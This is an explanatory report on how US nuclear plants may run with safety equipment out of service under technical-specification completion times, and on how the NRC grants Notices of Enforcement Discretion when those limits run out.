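# Operating Nuclear Reactors with Safety Equipment out of Service: Limiting Conditions, Time Limits and NRC Enforcement Discretion

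## Reactor safety equipment and the licence conditions that govern it

The operating licence of every commercial nuclear reactor in the United States sets out which safety equipment must be ready for use while the reactor runs. When a pump or generator breaks down or needs maintenance, the licence allows the plant to keep running for a fixed period, often a few days, while the company does the work. If the work takes longer, the reactor must shut down. Sometimes, when the work is nearly finished but the period is about to end, the company asks the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), not to enforce the limit for a short further time. If the NRC agrees, it issues a Notice of Enforcement Discretion.

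### Decay heat and redundant equipment

A reactor produces heat by splitting atoms of uranium and plutonium in a chain reaction. Control rods can stop the chain reaction in seconds, but the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and keep giving off heat as they decay. This decay heat starts at roughly 7% of the reactor's operating power before shutdown, according to Engineering Library's *Decay Heat*, which reproduces a US Department of Energy handbook. It may fall to about 2% within an hour and 1% within a day, after which it declines much more slowly.

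A plant that sends 1,000 megawatts of electricity to the grid makes about 3,000 megawatts of heat. Its decay heat is about 210 megawatts just after shutdown and about 30 megawatts, or 1 per cent of full power, a day later. Even 30 megawatts can boil away nearly 50 tonnes of water an hour. If the water is not replaced, the fuel is eventually uncovered, overheats and melts. The NGNP Alliance estimates in *Assurance of Nuclear Reactor Fuel Cooling and Integrity* that heat removal has to begin within tens of minutes of shutdown. The Alliance is an industry group that promotes a competing gas-cooled design, but its basic point that existing water-cooled reactors depend on active systems such as pumps is not in dispute.

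Several sets of pumps keep the reactor cool. Emergency core cooling pumps force water into the reactor if a pipe breaks. Residual heat removal pumps circulate the reactor's water through heat exchangers after a shutdown, and service water pumps bring in water from a river, lake or sea to carry the heat away. Most of these pumps run on electricity, which normally comes from the grid. If the grid connection fails, emergency diesel generators start automatically and supply power within seconds. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in March 2011, a tsunami flooded the diesel generators and the switchgear. Three reactors that had shut down safely after the earthquake lost their cooling, and their cores melted.

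Plants have more than one diesel generator because any one of them may fail to start when needed. Engineers group safety equipment into trains, each able to perform the same safety function without the others. A train might consist of one diesel generator, the switchgear it feeds and the pumps that draw on it. The legal source of this arrangement is the General Design Criteria, which the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, added to its regulations in 1971 as Appendix A to Part 50. The Commission's *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* tied them to an existing rule that required anyone applying to build a reactor to state its principal design criteria. Criterion 17, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *10 cfr 50 app a*, covers electric power and requires on-site supplies, including batteries, to be able "to perform their safety functions assuming a single failure".

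Under the single-failure criterion, designers assume that an accident happens and that one component then fails as well, and the plant must still cope. Several failures with one cause count as one, so a short circuit that disables three pumps is a single failure. The text of Appendix A that CustomsMobile carried in August 2026 still lists the need to design against single failures of passive parts of fluid systems, such as pipes, among matters awaiting further work.

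Suppose a reactor has two diesel generators, A and B, and either can power everything the plant needs in an emergency. When both are ready, B can carry the load even if the grid and A both fail. If mechanics take A apart for maintenance, B can still carry the load alone, so the plant keeps its safety function, but it has no backup if the grid and B both fail. Most time limits in a reactor licence apply to a plant in this condition, with enough working equipment to handle an accident but not enough to tolerate a further failure.

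### Operating modes

The equipment a reactor needs depends on what the reactor is doing, and licences sort its states into numbered modes. The numbering differs between the two types of US plant. In a pressurised-water reactor, high pressure keeps the water in the reactor from boiling, and the water passes its heat to a second circuit that makes steam. A boiling-water reactor makes steam in the reactor vessel itself. Mode 4 is hot shutdown at a pressurised-water reactor but cold shutdown at a boiling-water reactor, which can confuse readers of case documents.

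| Mode | Pressurised-water reactor | Boiling-water reactor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Power operation, above 5% of rated power | Power operation |
| 2 | Startup, at 5% of rated power or less | Startup |
| 3 | Hot standby: chain reaction stopped, coolant at about 350°F (177°C) or above | Hot shutdown: coolant above about 200°F (93°C) |
| 4 | Hot shutdown: coolant between about 200°F and 350°F | Cold shutdown: coolant at about 200°F or below |
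| 5 | Cold shutdown: coolant at about 200°F or below | Refuelling |
| 6 | Refuelling | (none) |

In cold shutdown the coolant is below its boiling point at atmospheric pressure, so a leak would release water and very little steam. The fuel still produces decay heat, so the plant still needs pumps and power. In practice, a plant ordered to shut down moves through these modes, usually from Mode 1 to a mode in which the licence no longer requires the broken equipment. That mode is not always cold shutdown. The NRC's *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*, a training text for boiling-water reactors, describes a change that lets plants stop at Mode 3, still hot, for many conditions.

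### The licensee and the NRC

The company that holds the operating licence, called the licensee, runs the plant and bears the legal responsibility for safety. The NRC restated this responsibility when it revised its inspection programme in 2026, saying that licensees must still correct every departure from the requirements, whether or not an inspector found it.

The NRC writes the rules, issues and amends the licences, inspects the plants and penalises violations. Its resident inspectors work at the plants, so they can check in person any equipment that is under a time limit, such as a broken pump. Each operating plant will keep at least two resident inspectors under the 2026 revision, but the NRC expects the revision to cut the hours of routine "baseline" inspection by 38%.

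Four regional offices, numbered I to IV, supervise the resident inspectors. For decades, each region supervised inspection in its own part of the country, while headquarters handled licensing through the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation. Older documents on enforcement discretion reflect that division. In April 2026 the NRC announced, in *Changes Ahead*, that it would bring inspection staff from headquarters and all four regions into one new office. The NRC's *Office of the Chief Nuclear Reactor Inspector* now lists the regions and the enforcement staff as part of that office. The regions still supervise the residents but report through a different chain.

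### Technical specifications

A reactor's technical specifications are the part of its licence that sets its operating limits. Congress required them in section 182a of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, and a regulation of December 1968, section 50.36 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.36), sets out what they must contain. They derive from the plant's safety analysis, the calculations the applicant used to show that the design could withstand specified accidents. In an example from the NRC's training manual, the analysis uses a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, so the specifications set that pressure as the limit.

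The specifications are part of the licence, so a licensee cannot change them on its own authority. It has to apply for a licence amendment, which the NRC reviews after giving the public an opportunity to take part. A licensee with twelve hours left to repair a broken generator therefore cannot extend the deadline itself.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical specifications* defines safety limits as bounds on important physical quantities, set to protect the barriers that hold in radioactive material. For boiling-water reactors, the limits cover thermal power, the margin before the fuel begins to lose contact with liquid water, coolant pressure and the water level in the vessel. A licensee that exceeds a safety limit must shut the reactor down, notify the NRC, and investigate and record the cause. It may not restart the reactor until the Commission authorises it. The same rule requires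 automatic protective devices to be set so that they correct a problem before the quantity reaches its safety limit.

A limiting condition for operation (LCO) concerns equipment as well as physical quantities. The regulation defines LCOs as the "lowest functional capability or performance levels of equipment required for safe operation". An LCO might require two diesel generators to be operable, meaning that each can do its job and that everything it depends on, such as fuel and cooling water, works too. When the plant does not meet the condition, the licensee must shut down or "follow any remedial action permitted by the technical specifications" until it does. The second option allows a plant to run with equipment out of service. After the repair, the licensee can return to normal operation without the special authorisation it would need after breaching a safety limit.

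A plant can withstand an accident with one generator, but the single-failure criterion requires two so that it can withstand an accident and a further failure together. This mostly explains how a plant can be allowed to run with one generator for a while, even though the definition makes two the lowest level required for safe operation. The licence allows it on the ground that an accident and a failure of the remaining train are unlikely to coincide in a short period. How short that period should be is a separate judgement. Section 50.36 gives no number of hours or days, so each plant's own specifications set the limits, which are called completion times.

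The specifications also contain surveillance requirements, which are periodic tests and inspections of whether equipment still works, such as a monthly test start of a diesel generator. Licensees often learn from these tests that they no longer meet a limiting condition. The remaining categories cover fixed design features and administrative matters such as staffing, procedures and reports.

### From custom specifications to the 1995 rule

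At first each plant had its own custom specifications. These covered the required categories but varied widely in content, and licensee staff and NRC inspectors interpreted them differently. In the 1970s the NRC began issuing standard specifications for each reactor manufacturer's designs. New plants used these as a template and many older plants converted to them, but a few custom sets survived for decades. One of those, from Nine Mile Point in New York State, is the example in the training manual.

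Standard wording did not limit the length of the specifications. The 1968 regulation had no clear test for what belonged in them, and over the years the NRC and its licensees put in nearly every requirement that governed operation. Applications for amendments increased several-fold. In its notice of the 1995 rule (Federal Register, 1995), the Commission concluded that the longer specifications and additional applications had drawn attention away from more important requirements, with an "adverse but unquantifiable impact on safety".

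Fixing the technical specifications took thirteen years. A 1982 proposal would have split them into two classes, with NRC approval needed only for changes to the first, but the agency could not decide how to divide them and postponed the proposal. Two studies in 1985, one by NRC staff and one by an industry committee, recommended fixed criteria and a complete rewrite. The NRC published three criteria in 1987, a set of improved standard specifications in September 1992 and a fourth criterion in 1993. The final rule took effect on 18 August 1995.

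Under that rule, a plant's specifications must include a limiting condition for anything that meets at least one of the four criteria. The first covers control-room instruments that reveal serious deterioration of the boundary holding the reactor's coolant. The second covers the starting conditions that the accident analysis assumes, such as the water level in a pool that condenses escaping steam. The third covers equipment that the analysis relies on to limit an accident, such as emergency cooling. The fourth covers anything else that operating experience or risk assessment has shown to be significant for public health and safety. Licensees could move everything that met none of the criteria to documents they control.

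Only three comment letters arrived. One commenter argued that moving requirements out of the licence would weaken enforcement and leave the public fewer amendments to contest. The commenter also found it curious that an industry and an agency that claimed to quantify the risks of nuclear power could not quantify this one, and suggested that the harm might not exist. The Commission replied that it could still enforce commitments outside the specifications, and that each move would require an amendment open to public participation. It conceded the uncertainty about this harm but went ahead, relying on a reasoned judgement about attention to support the safety benefit, which it had not measured.

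The rule also applied less widely than its wording suggests, because it did not require holders of licences issued before August 1995 to propose any change. Nearly every reactor running today had its licence by then. Many licence holders converted to the improved format anyway, because it was easier to use and the NRC gave priority to full conversions.

Section 50.36 still had its four criteria as of July 2026, but much around it was changing. Executive Order 14300, which President Donald Trump signed in May 2025, directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale, and the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) counted 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents in the programme. A large proposal in July, which the NRC described in *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would allow departures from the General Design Criteria, which contain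 the single-failure criterion, without a formal exemption. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told Power Magazine that the Commission aimed to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027 (*NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). A second proposal followed in September. Technical specifications are not among the main changes that gHale (2026) listed for it in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, or among the main provisions of the July proposal.

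### Probabilistic risk assessment

The single-failure criterion is a yes-or-no test, so a plant with one train out of service fails it regardless of how important the train is or how long the repair takes. To distinguish between such cases, engineers use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which models how combinations of failures could lead to an accident. Analysts begin with events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe or the loss of the grid. For each event, they trace what happens if each pump, generator or operator action succeeds or fails, and they estimate the chance of each failure, largely from the records of similar equipment. They then add up the likelihoods of all the paths that end in severe fuel damage.

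The total is the core damage frequency, the estimated chance per year that the reactor's fuel is severely damaged. A value of one in 100,000 per year means that, if the model is right, 100,000 such reactors each running for a year would have one such accident between them on average. Core damage may not harm the public, because the containment building may hold the radioactive material in. Analysts can take generator A out of the model, run it again and see how far the estimate rises, then do the same for a pump.

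By 1995 the NRC had approved several longer repair periods based on such calculations. The July 2026 proposal would also let licensees use core damage frequency to help show that a change to a plant is minor enough to make without prior approval.

A risk model includes only the failures that its makers thought to include, and the Commission acknowledged a version of this problem in 1995. One commenter considered operating experience too subjective and wanted it removed from the fourth criterion. The Commission kept it because some risk models were not sophisticated enough to capture everything people had learned from operating plants.

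## What the rules say: operating for a fixed time with equipment out of service

Many plants' technical specifications follow one of the NRC's standard templates. The current edition of the NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications* for Westinghouse plants, a large family of pressurised-water reactors, is Revision 5, from September 2021. The NRC keeps the generic changes it has approved since then in a separate version. Square brackets mark values that differ from plant to plant. A template becomes binding only when the NRC writes it into a plant's licence.

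### The parts of a limiting condition

An LCO begins with the requirement, often in a single sentence. For electric power, the template requires two connections to the grid and two diesel generators. Some plants must also have working load sequencers, which connect pumps to a generator in stages. The applicability comes next and gives the modes in which the requirement holds. For these power sources, those are Modes 1 to 4, from full power down to hot shutdown. A separate LCO covers the colder modes.

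Below that is a table with three columns. The first lists conditions, which are ways the plant can fall short, such as one generator being inoperable. The second gives the required action for each condition, and the third the completion time. For example, operators have 15 minutes to start adding boron, which absorbs neutrons, if the margin keeping a shut-down reactor from restarting is too small, and seven days to repair one train of an exhaust-air filter. Where the completion time is "immediately", they must act without delay but in a controlled manner. The table usually ends with a condition for missed deadlines, which requires operators to put the plant in a shutdown mode within a set number of hours.

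Under LCO 3.0.2, a general rule that applies to every LCO, the licensee must take the required actions on time but may drop an unfinished one once the equipment works again. The NRC's *Clarification of the Term "Operable" as It Applies to Single Failure Criterion* (1980), sent to all reactor licensees as Generic Letter 80-30, describes the permitted time as "a temporary relaxation of the single failure criterion".

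### One broken generator, hour by hour

Suppose a Westinghouse plant with two trains is running at full power. At 08:00 on Monday generator A fails its monthly test, and the senior operator on shift declares it inoperable.

By 09:00 the operators must check that both grid connections have power and that their circuit breakers are in the right positions. If the grid failed now, train A would have no supply. The operators repeat the check every eight hours, or every ten if they use the 25% leeway the template allows for recurring tasks.

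They also have to check train B. Suppose its service water pump is already out for repair, while train A's pump is running on grid power but would stop if the grid failed. Within four hours of discovering this overlap, the licensee must declare train A's pump inoperable too. The plant must then follow the far stricter rules for losing both pumps, which usually means starting to shut down.

By 08:00 on Tuesday the licensee must either show that generator B does not share A's fault or start B to confirm it runs. If bad fuel stopped A, for instance, B may have the same fuel in its tank. The 24-hour limit is one of the bracketed values.

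The repair is due within 72 hours, by 08:00 on Thursday. (Plants with an approved programme can use their risk models to calculate a longer limit, up to 30 days.) If A is still out of service at the deadline, the reactor must be in hot standby, Mode 3, by 14:00 that day and in hot shutdown, Mode 4, by 20:00. Both periods run from 08:00, so a plant that reaches Mode 3 early has more time to reach Mode 4. If the mechanics finish the repair at noon, partway through the shutdown, the operators can stop shutting down and return to power.

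The plant can therefore take 84 hours to go from the failed test to hot shutdown. It may then stay in Mode 4 with the generator still broken, even though the LCO continues to apply there.

Losing a second power source sharply shortens the time allowed. The hours in the table run from when the operators declare the loss, assuming they restore nothing.

| Out of service | Time to restore a source | Hot standby (Mode 3) by | Hot shutdown (Mode 4) by |
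|---|---|---|---|
| One grid connection | 72 hours | Hour 78 | Hour 84 |
| One diesel generator | 72 hours | Hour 78 | Hour 84 |
| Both grid connections | 24 hours | Hour 30 | Hour 36 |
| One grid connection and one generator | 12 hours | Hour 18 | Hour 24 |
| Both generators | 2 hours | Hour 8 | Hour 14 |
| Three or more of the four sources | None | Hour 7 | Hour 13 |

Suppose a storm takes out one grid connection at 08:00 on Wednesday, while mechanics are still working on generator A. The plant has until 20:00 to restore either the connection or the generator. If the connection comes back at 18:00, the 12-hour limit ends, but A's original deadline of Thursday morning still applies. If generator B had failed on Wednesday instead of the grid connection, the plant would have had only until 10:00, because with both generators out, a grid failure would leave it with only batteries.

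Even in the worst of these states, a plant is allowed some time before it must shut down. An NRC regulatory guide on power sources gives a practical reason. A large reactor that stops suddenly can disturb the grid, which the plant now relies on for power. With a few hours' notice, the grid's dispatcher can raise output at other power stations or disconnect some customers. If the failure comes at a time of peak demand, the plant can also wait until demand falls.

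Individual licences differ from the template. In an example from *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #5*, a guide by the US advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, a reactor with no working generator has 12 hours to shut down. Some of the template's figures date back to at least 1980, when the NRC sent out model text that allowed 72 hours with one generator out of service and 24 hours with both grid connections out.

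### LCO 3.0.3, the default

The tables deal mostly with single failures. The NRC explained in 1980 that there are too many possible combinations of failures to list, so a general rule has to cover the rest. That rule, LCO 3.0.3, applies when the plant has not carried out a required action and the table gives no further step, when no listed condition fits, or when the table refers to it, as it does for the loss of three power sources. Operators must begin to act within one hour. They must have the reactor in Mode 3 within 7 hours, Mode 4 within 13 and Mode 5, cold shutdown, within 37, all counted from when the rule began to apply. They can stop the shutdown if repairs return the plant to a listed condition whose time limit has not run out.

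The 1980 letter illustrates the rule with containment spray, a system that cools and cleans the air inside the containment building after an accident. The specifications required two spray systems but had an entry only for the loss of one, so a plant that lost both had to shut down under LCO 3.0.3.

The first version of the rule, from 1975, gave a pressurised-water reactor only one hour to reach hot standby (Mode 3), according to slides from the industry's Technical Specifications Task Force that the NRC has published. The April 1980 letter still had that limit. Later that year the NRC changed it to one hour to start the shutdown and six more to reach Mode 3. The recorded reason was that operators needed the first hour to prepare an orderly shutdown and coordinate with the grid's dispatcher.

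LCO 3.0.3 sets the same time limits however serious the failure is. A plant that has lost every instrument for detecting small coolant leaks gets the same hour as one that has lost most of its electric power. The task force, which drafts generic changes on behalf of reactor owners, proposed relaxing these limits in a change called TSTF-585. The draft would let a licensee, in certain circumstances, wait 24 hours before starting to shut down and use the time for repairs, preparation or a request to the NRC for relief.

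The delay was to depend on a numerical limit on risk. Notes of a later discussion, in the NRC's files, give the leak detectors as an example of an obviously low-risk loss that the plants' risk models do not include. A strict numerical test would have ruled out the delay in the kind of case that inspired the proposal, so the task force agreed to look for other criteria for such cases. A Westinghouse product catalogue now lists the change as TSTF-585-A, where the "A" marks NRC approval. The NRC's *Callaway Plant Unit 1, Application to Revise Technical Specifications to Adopt TSTF-585* (2026) shows that the Callaway plant in Missouri has applied to use it. At plants that adopt the change, the response to an unlisted failure will depend more on the licensee's own judgement of risk, made within hours of the failure.

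### Restarting and chaining the clocks

When failures of the same kind overlap, the NRC's template limits how much a later failure can extend the time a reactor may run with equipment out of service. Suppose generator A fails at 08:00 on Monday and B fails at 08:00 on Wednesday. Mechanics get A running by 09:30 on Wednesday, within the two hours allowed when both are out, but B is still broken. The template gives B the earlier of two deadlines: 72 hours after its own failure, which is 08:00 on Saturday, or 24 hours after A's original deadline of 08:00 on Thursday. B therefore has until 08:00 on Friday.

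The rule applies only when the outages overlap. If A had returned to service on Wednesday morning and B had failed an hour later, the plant would have met the LCO in between, and B would have had its full 72 hours. For some equipment, such as certain groups of valves, a note in the table gives each item its own clock from the beginning. The 24-hour extension does not apply to those items.

Chains of different failures are harder to control. For example, a grid connection might fail, then generator A before the connection is restored, then the other connection before A is restored. Each item has its own completion time, so the licensee might meet all of them without the plant ever having its full set of power sources. According to the template, "operation could continue indefinitely without ever restoring systems to meet the LCO", which would be inconsistent with the basis of the completion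 times. The template therefore requires administrative controls (the licensee's own procedures) that limit the total time for any unbroken run of such conditions.

It gives no number for the cap. Some licences have included one. For example, one plant's licence allowed 7 days to repair a generator, with an outer limit of 14 days from the first discovery that the plant did not meet the LCO. A number in the licence is stronger protection because the licensee needs an amendment to change it.

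### Starting up with equipment already out

Completion times are meant for a plant that is already running when something breaks. Without LCO 3.0.4, a licensee could leave a generator disassembled at the end of a refuelling outage, start the reactor and use the 72 hours to finish the work. Under LCO 3.0.4, a plant that does not meet an LCO may not move up into a mode where that LCO applies unless the required actions would let it stay in that mode indefinitely, the licensee has assessed and managed the risk, or the individual specification allows it.

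According to the NRC's training manual, the option of a risk assessment is one of several relaxations that came in as the NRC made more use of risk models. A note at the head of the table for diesel generators rules out this option, so a licensee cannot use a risk assessment to justify starting up with a generator out of service.

Another relaxation accidentally made it possible for a plant to begin its startup with a broken generator. The Technical Specifications Task Force had proposed letting plants end many required shutdowns in Mode 4 rather than go on to cold shutdown, so a plant could remain in Mode 4 indefinitely with a generator out of service. But the first option in LCO 3.0.4 lets a plant enter any mode in which it may stay indefinitely, so a plant in cold shutdown could also have moved up to Mode 4 without repairing the generator. The NRC asked for a correction in July 2009, and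 the task force revised every affected action. The generator table now has a note that stops plants from using this option to enter Mode 4 during startup but still lets them enter it while shutting down.

### When a support system fails

One failure in a support system can disable a long list of other equipment. The 1980 letter defined equipment as "operable" only if both its normal and emergency power sources worked. Under a literal reading, the loss of generator A made every pump on train A inoperable and would have started each pump's own time limit. A companion rule instead let the licensee apply the generator's 72-hour limit to all the pumps, as long as the normal supply and all the matching equipment on the other train worked. If either condition was not met, the plant had to shut down.

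The current definition of "operable" requires normal "or" emergency power, so a pump on train A that still has grid power is operable while its generator is out. The protection against losing the matching equipment on train B during that time has moved into the generator's own table. It is the four-hour step that applied to the two service water pumps.

When a support system fails, LCO 3.0.6 lets the licensee follow only that system's time limit and ignore the limits for the systems it supports. The licensee must then check whether the plant has completely lost a safety function, for example because cooling water has failed on one train and a pump has failed on the other. If it has, the licensee must take the stricter actions required for that loss.

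Two later rules let a licensee delay declaring that equipment does not meet its LCO. The first covers snubbers, which restrain pipes during an earthquake. If some fail, the licensee can delay declaring that the equipment they protect does not meet its LCO for up to 72 hours if one train is affected, or 12 hours if more than one is. The second covers barriers such as doors, walls and floor plugs, and allows up to 30 days if at least one train remains operable with its own barriers sound. Both rules require the licensee to assess and manage the risk. The equipment's own completion time does not run during the delay, so protection can be weakened for longer than the time listed in its table.

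### Who decides that equipment is inoperable

All these limits depend on a decision by the licensee. Under the NRC's template, the completion time normally begins when a senior licensed operator on the shift "makes the determination that an LCO is not met". Because the "time of discovery" had been unclear, the task force proposed a definition and an example in a package of twelve changes that the NRC reviewed. Specifying who makes the decision does not limit how long it may take. If a generator shows unusual vibration on Monday and engineers conclude on Thursday that it could not have done its job, the 72 hours run from Thursday.

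Hidden failures widen the gap. A standby generator is idle most of the time, so if it breaks the day after a successful monthly test, there may be no sign of the failure until the next one. Tests are usually 31 days apart, and the 25% leeway extends that to nearly 39. The plant could therefore go more than five weeks without the generator before the three days allowed for repair begin. The completion time limits only how long a licensee may knowingly run without the equipment, while the testing schedule limits how long a failure can go unnoticed.

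A missed test can add still more time. A licensee that discovers it has missed one may delay declaring the LCO unmet for up to 24 hours or the full test interval, whichever is longer. For a monthly test, that is up to 31 more days. The licensee must have a reasonable expectation that the equipment will pass, and must evaluate the risk if the delay exceeds 24 hours. It cannot use the delay for equipment with a known failure, because that equipment counts as having failed its test even if nobody has performed one.

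The NRC has been trying to define "operable" precisely since at least 1980. It wrote Generic Letter 80-30 because it had found that licensees might be misunderstanding the term. The NRC asked every licensee to propose, within 30 days, the new definition and general rules for its own specifications. It also wanted procedures for checking plant logs promptly after finding a component inoperable and before taking one out of service. The second check matters because a mechanic who removes a working pump from train A may not know that the matching pump on train B has already failed.

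Later guidance concerns how sure the licensee has to be that equipment is operable. The current version, the NRC's *Operability Determinations* (2019), is a chapter of its inspection manual and was still listed as active in early 2026. It tells inspectors to expect a continuous assessment of operability, which starts from a presumption that equipment is operable and requires reasonable assurance rather than proof. There is a good case for this, because large plants constantly find minor defects, and a rule that treated every unanswered question as a failure would force shutdowns over trivial matters. But the presumption favours continued operation, and the company that makes the judgement loses money if the reactor stops.

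Michael Peck, a former NRC senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, challenged one such judgement in a formal dissent within the agency in 2013. Peck argued that newly studied faults nearby could shake the plant harder than the earthquake assumed in its licensed safety analysis. In Peck's view, the licensee had used the wrong standard to judge its equipment operable, and the reactors should not run until it had resolved the matter. The NRC rejected the dissent in 2014, concluding that an earlier analysis of a large earthquake on the Hosgri fault already covered the expected shaking. The two sides agreed on the definition of "operable" but disagreed about which analysis the equipment had to satisfy, a question that completion times do not address.

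The NRC's main safeguard is to review a sample of these judgements. Under the NRC's *Operability Determinations and Functionality Assessments* (2026), an inspection procedure in force since 1 July, inspectors must examine at least 13 a year at a site with one reactor. The planned range is 13 to 19 at those sites, 17 to 23 at sites with two reactors and 20 to 28 at sites with three. The budget for a one-reactor site is 87 to 113 hours, or six to seven hours for each judgement, which is enough time to follow an engineering argument and question it. Inspectors usually check the licensee's reasoning after the plant has already acted on it. The safeguard is weaker where nobody recognised a problem, because there is then no written assessment to review.

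### The July 2026 proposal and section 50.36

The proposed rule that the NRC (2026) announced on 1 July does not appear to change the legal basis for any of this. *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026), in the American Nuclear Society's magazine Nuclear News, covers 17 provisions, and Section 50.36 is not among them. The proposal is about 550 pages long, though, and could contain a small conforming edit to that section. It appeared in the Federal Register on 16 July, and the comment period ended on 31 August.

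The proposal could still affect time limits indirectly. Its new sections 50.220 and 52.220 would let applicants and licensees substitute risk-informed or performance-based criteria for existing prescriptive requirements. A reactor whose safety analysis rested on different criteria could have different limiting conditions. The NRC's February list, *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026), includes a separate high-priority rule on "Reactor Licensing, Decommissioning, and Operational Oversight", whose title is broad enough to cover technical specifications.

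The NRC can change the time limits without a new regulation, because section 50.36 does not set them. It can approve a generic change such as TSTF-585 and then amend the licences of the plants that ask for it.

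## What the rules say: enforcement discretion when the time runs out

Suppose the mechanics repairing generator A find a cracked part, and its replacement will not reach the plant until Thursday morning. The generator failed at 08:00 on Monday, so its 72-hour completion time ends at 08:00 on Thursday. The mechanics expect to finish and test the repair by midnight that night, 16 hours after the completion time ends.

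The licensee can comply. The operators would begin shutting the reactor down on Thursday morning and return it to power after the repair. This needs no permission from the NRC.

The licensee can also ask the NRC to change the licence, for example by allowing 96 hours on this one occasion. The NRC normally gives the public 30 days to comment on a proposed amendment, but 10 CFR 50.91 allows two faster routes. The NRC can issue an emergency amendment first and publish the notice afterwards if delay would force a plant to shut down or reduce power, or prevent it from restarting or raising power. An emergency amendment must also involve "no significant hazards consideration", which broadly means that it does not make an accident much more likely or much worse, or greatly reduce a safety margin. The NRC can issue an exigent amendment if there is time for some public notice but not for the full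 30 days. If the licensee caused the rush by applying late, the NRC will not waive the usual notice.

Section 50.54(x) allows a licensee to depart from its licence without asking the NRC first in an emergency, when the plant's staff must act immediately to protect public health and safety. A repair delayed by a late spare part does not meet that condition.

The remaining route is a Notice of Enforcement Discretion (NOED), in which the NRC agrees not to enforce the time limit for, say, 16 hours. Appendix F of the NRC's Enforcement Manual, *Notices of Enforcement Discretion* (2023), contains the procedure and the reasoning. The NRC regards full power and cold shutdown as the two safest states for a reactor, and considers moving between them, which engineers call a transient, a possible source of added risk. If the generator will be back in service within a day, shutting down and restarting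 the reactor may add more risk than it removes.

### Why the NRC prefers an amendment

Unlike an amendment, which changes the licence so that the plant stays in compliance, a notice of enforcement discretion (NOED) leaves the licence unchanged, and the licensee breaks it with the NRC's knowledge. The public also has less say, and the NRC (1995) gave the lack of advance notice and participation as a reason to check that a licensee could not have avoided its emergency.

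An emergency amendment, like a NOED, is issued without advance notice. But the tests for an emergency amendment are in a regulation, while the criteria for a NOED are in a staff manual. According to the NRC's *Enforcement Guidance*, the manual is for internal use, and a failure to follow it does not invalidate an enforcement action.

The NRC will consider a NOED only if an amendment or other licensing action cannot resolve the problem in time and the licensee could not reasonably have avoided it. A short NOED can cover the days that the licensee needs to write an amendment request and the NRC needs to review it. However, the NOED does not guarantee the amendment, and if the NRC has not issued the amendment when the NOED expires, the plant must follow its existing licence. The NRC can extend the NOED if its own review is taking longer than expected, but only before the original NOED expires.

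Plants that can calculate risk-informed completion times should rarely need a NOED, because their limits can run to 30 days, which is usually long enough to get a license amendment.

### When a licensee may ask

The problem must be unexpected, and complying with the licence must risk at least one of four undesirable results. The most common concern is an unnecessary shutdown, power reduction or other transient. The others are an equipment test or realignment that does not suit the plant's current state, a startup delay with no safety benefit, and a shutdown during severe weather that could weaken an already strained grid.

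A licensee cannot use a NOED to carry out planned maintenance, troubleshoot maintenance problems, exceed a safety limit or excuse a breach of a regulation. It also cannot request one after the violation has happened, or after the NRC has refused an amendment on the same issue for technical reasons. A NOED is unavailable to a plant that the NRC has placed under special oversight during a shutdown caused by poor performance.

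The condition about foresight is the hardest to apply. The NRC warns licensees that they may not "just plan on requesting a NOED once something breaks", and under its checklist staff must refuse a request if the licensee has not explained why it could not reasonably have avoided the need. Under Appendix F, however, staff should not exclude a NOED solely because the licensee knew something beforehand that could have prevented the situation. Prior knowledge therefore counts against a licensee but does not automatically disqualify it. If the plant's engineers had seen the generator's vibration rising for two months, the NRC would have to decide within hours how much they should have done about it.

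### The eight points in a request

The licensee must cover eight points, first orally and then in writing:

1. Why an amendment will not work, why it could not reasonably have avoided the need for a NOED, and what it did if the same problem arose before.
2. Which licence conditions it will break, when the problem began and when the completion time ends.
3. What caused the problem, and whether the same cause could affect other equipment.
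4. What the safety and security concerns are, including other equipment out of service, threats to the power supply and the weather forecast.
5. How and when it will fix the problem, including tests after the repair, with a high likelihood of finishing within the time requested.
6. What compensatory measures it has taken and will take.
7. Why the added risk will be no more than minimal.
8. That its own safety review body has approved the request, and that a written version will follow within two working days.

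For the third point, the licensee only needs to identify a likely cause, because a full investigation would take too long. In the example, it would have to explain why generator B is unlikely to have the same crack.

Each compensatory measure must make an accident less likely to start, make the remaining equipment more likely to be available, or help operators respond. The NRC's *Operations* (2005), an earlier version of the guidance, gives the example of a failure in a pump that supplies cooling water to the steam generators. The licensee could postpone tests in which a mistake might stop the reactor suddenly and require the other pumps. It could also station operators beside equipment they might have to start by hand.

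For the seventh point, the licensee can show that the extra time adds no more than a one-in-two-million chance of core damage and a one-in-twenty-million chance of a large release before people nearby can leave. These figures are not pass-fail limits, and the licensee may make a qualitative argument instead.

The NRC describes the aim as "no net increase" in risk but explains the phrase inconsistently. One explanation compares the risk of continued operation, after compensatory measures, with the estimated risk of a transient. Another allows any increase that is not "significant" and keeps the plant within the risk level accepted during routine maintenance. A plant could pass one test and fail the other. For example, if a shutdown would be unusually risky, continued operation could be safer even at a risk above the maintenance level. If a shutdown would be very safe, continued operation could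 add a small risk that is acceptable for maintenance but still a net increase.

The text is also inconsistent about how long a request can be before it needs extra justification. Under the fifth of the eight points, a licensee that wants more than 72 hours must explain why it could not obtain an emergency amendment or other longer-term solution within that time. The main text and the staff checklist set the threshold at five days, so a licensee asking for four days would need the extra justification only under the fifth point. The NRC treats these periods as guidelines and makes the final decision on duration, so the discrepancy may matter little in practice.

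### The call and the decision

Licensees are supposed to raise problems early. On Wednesday afternoon, the licensee in the example would tell its resident inspector and the NRC project manager who handles its licence about the cracked part. If they thought there was no time for an amendment, they would arrange a preliminary call during office hours, and the licensee would send its draft request.

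The formal call normally goes through a recorded line at the NRC's headquarters operations centre, but the Regional Administrator, who heads the regional office, can decide to use an unrecorded line. Anyone who wants a copy of a recording must file a Freedom of Information Act request.

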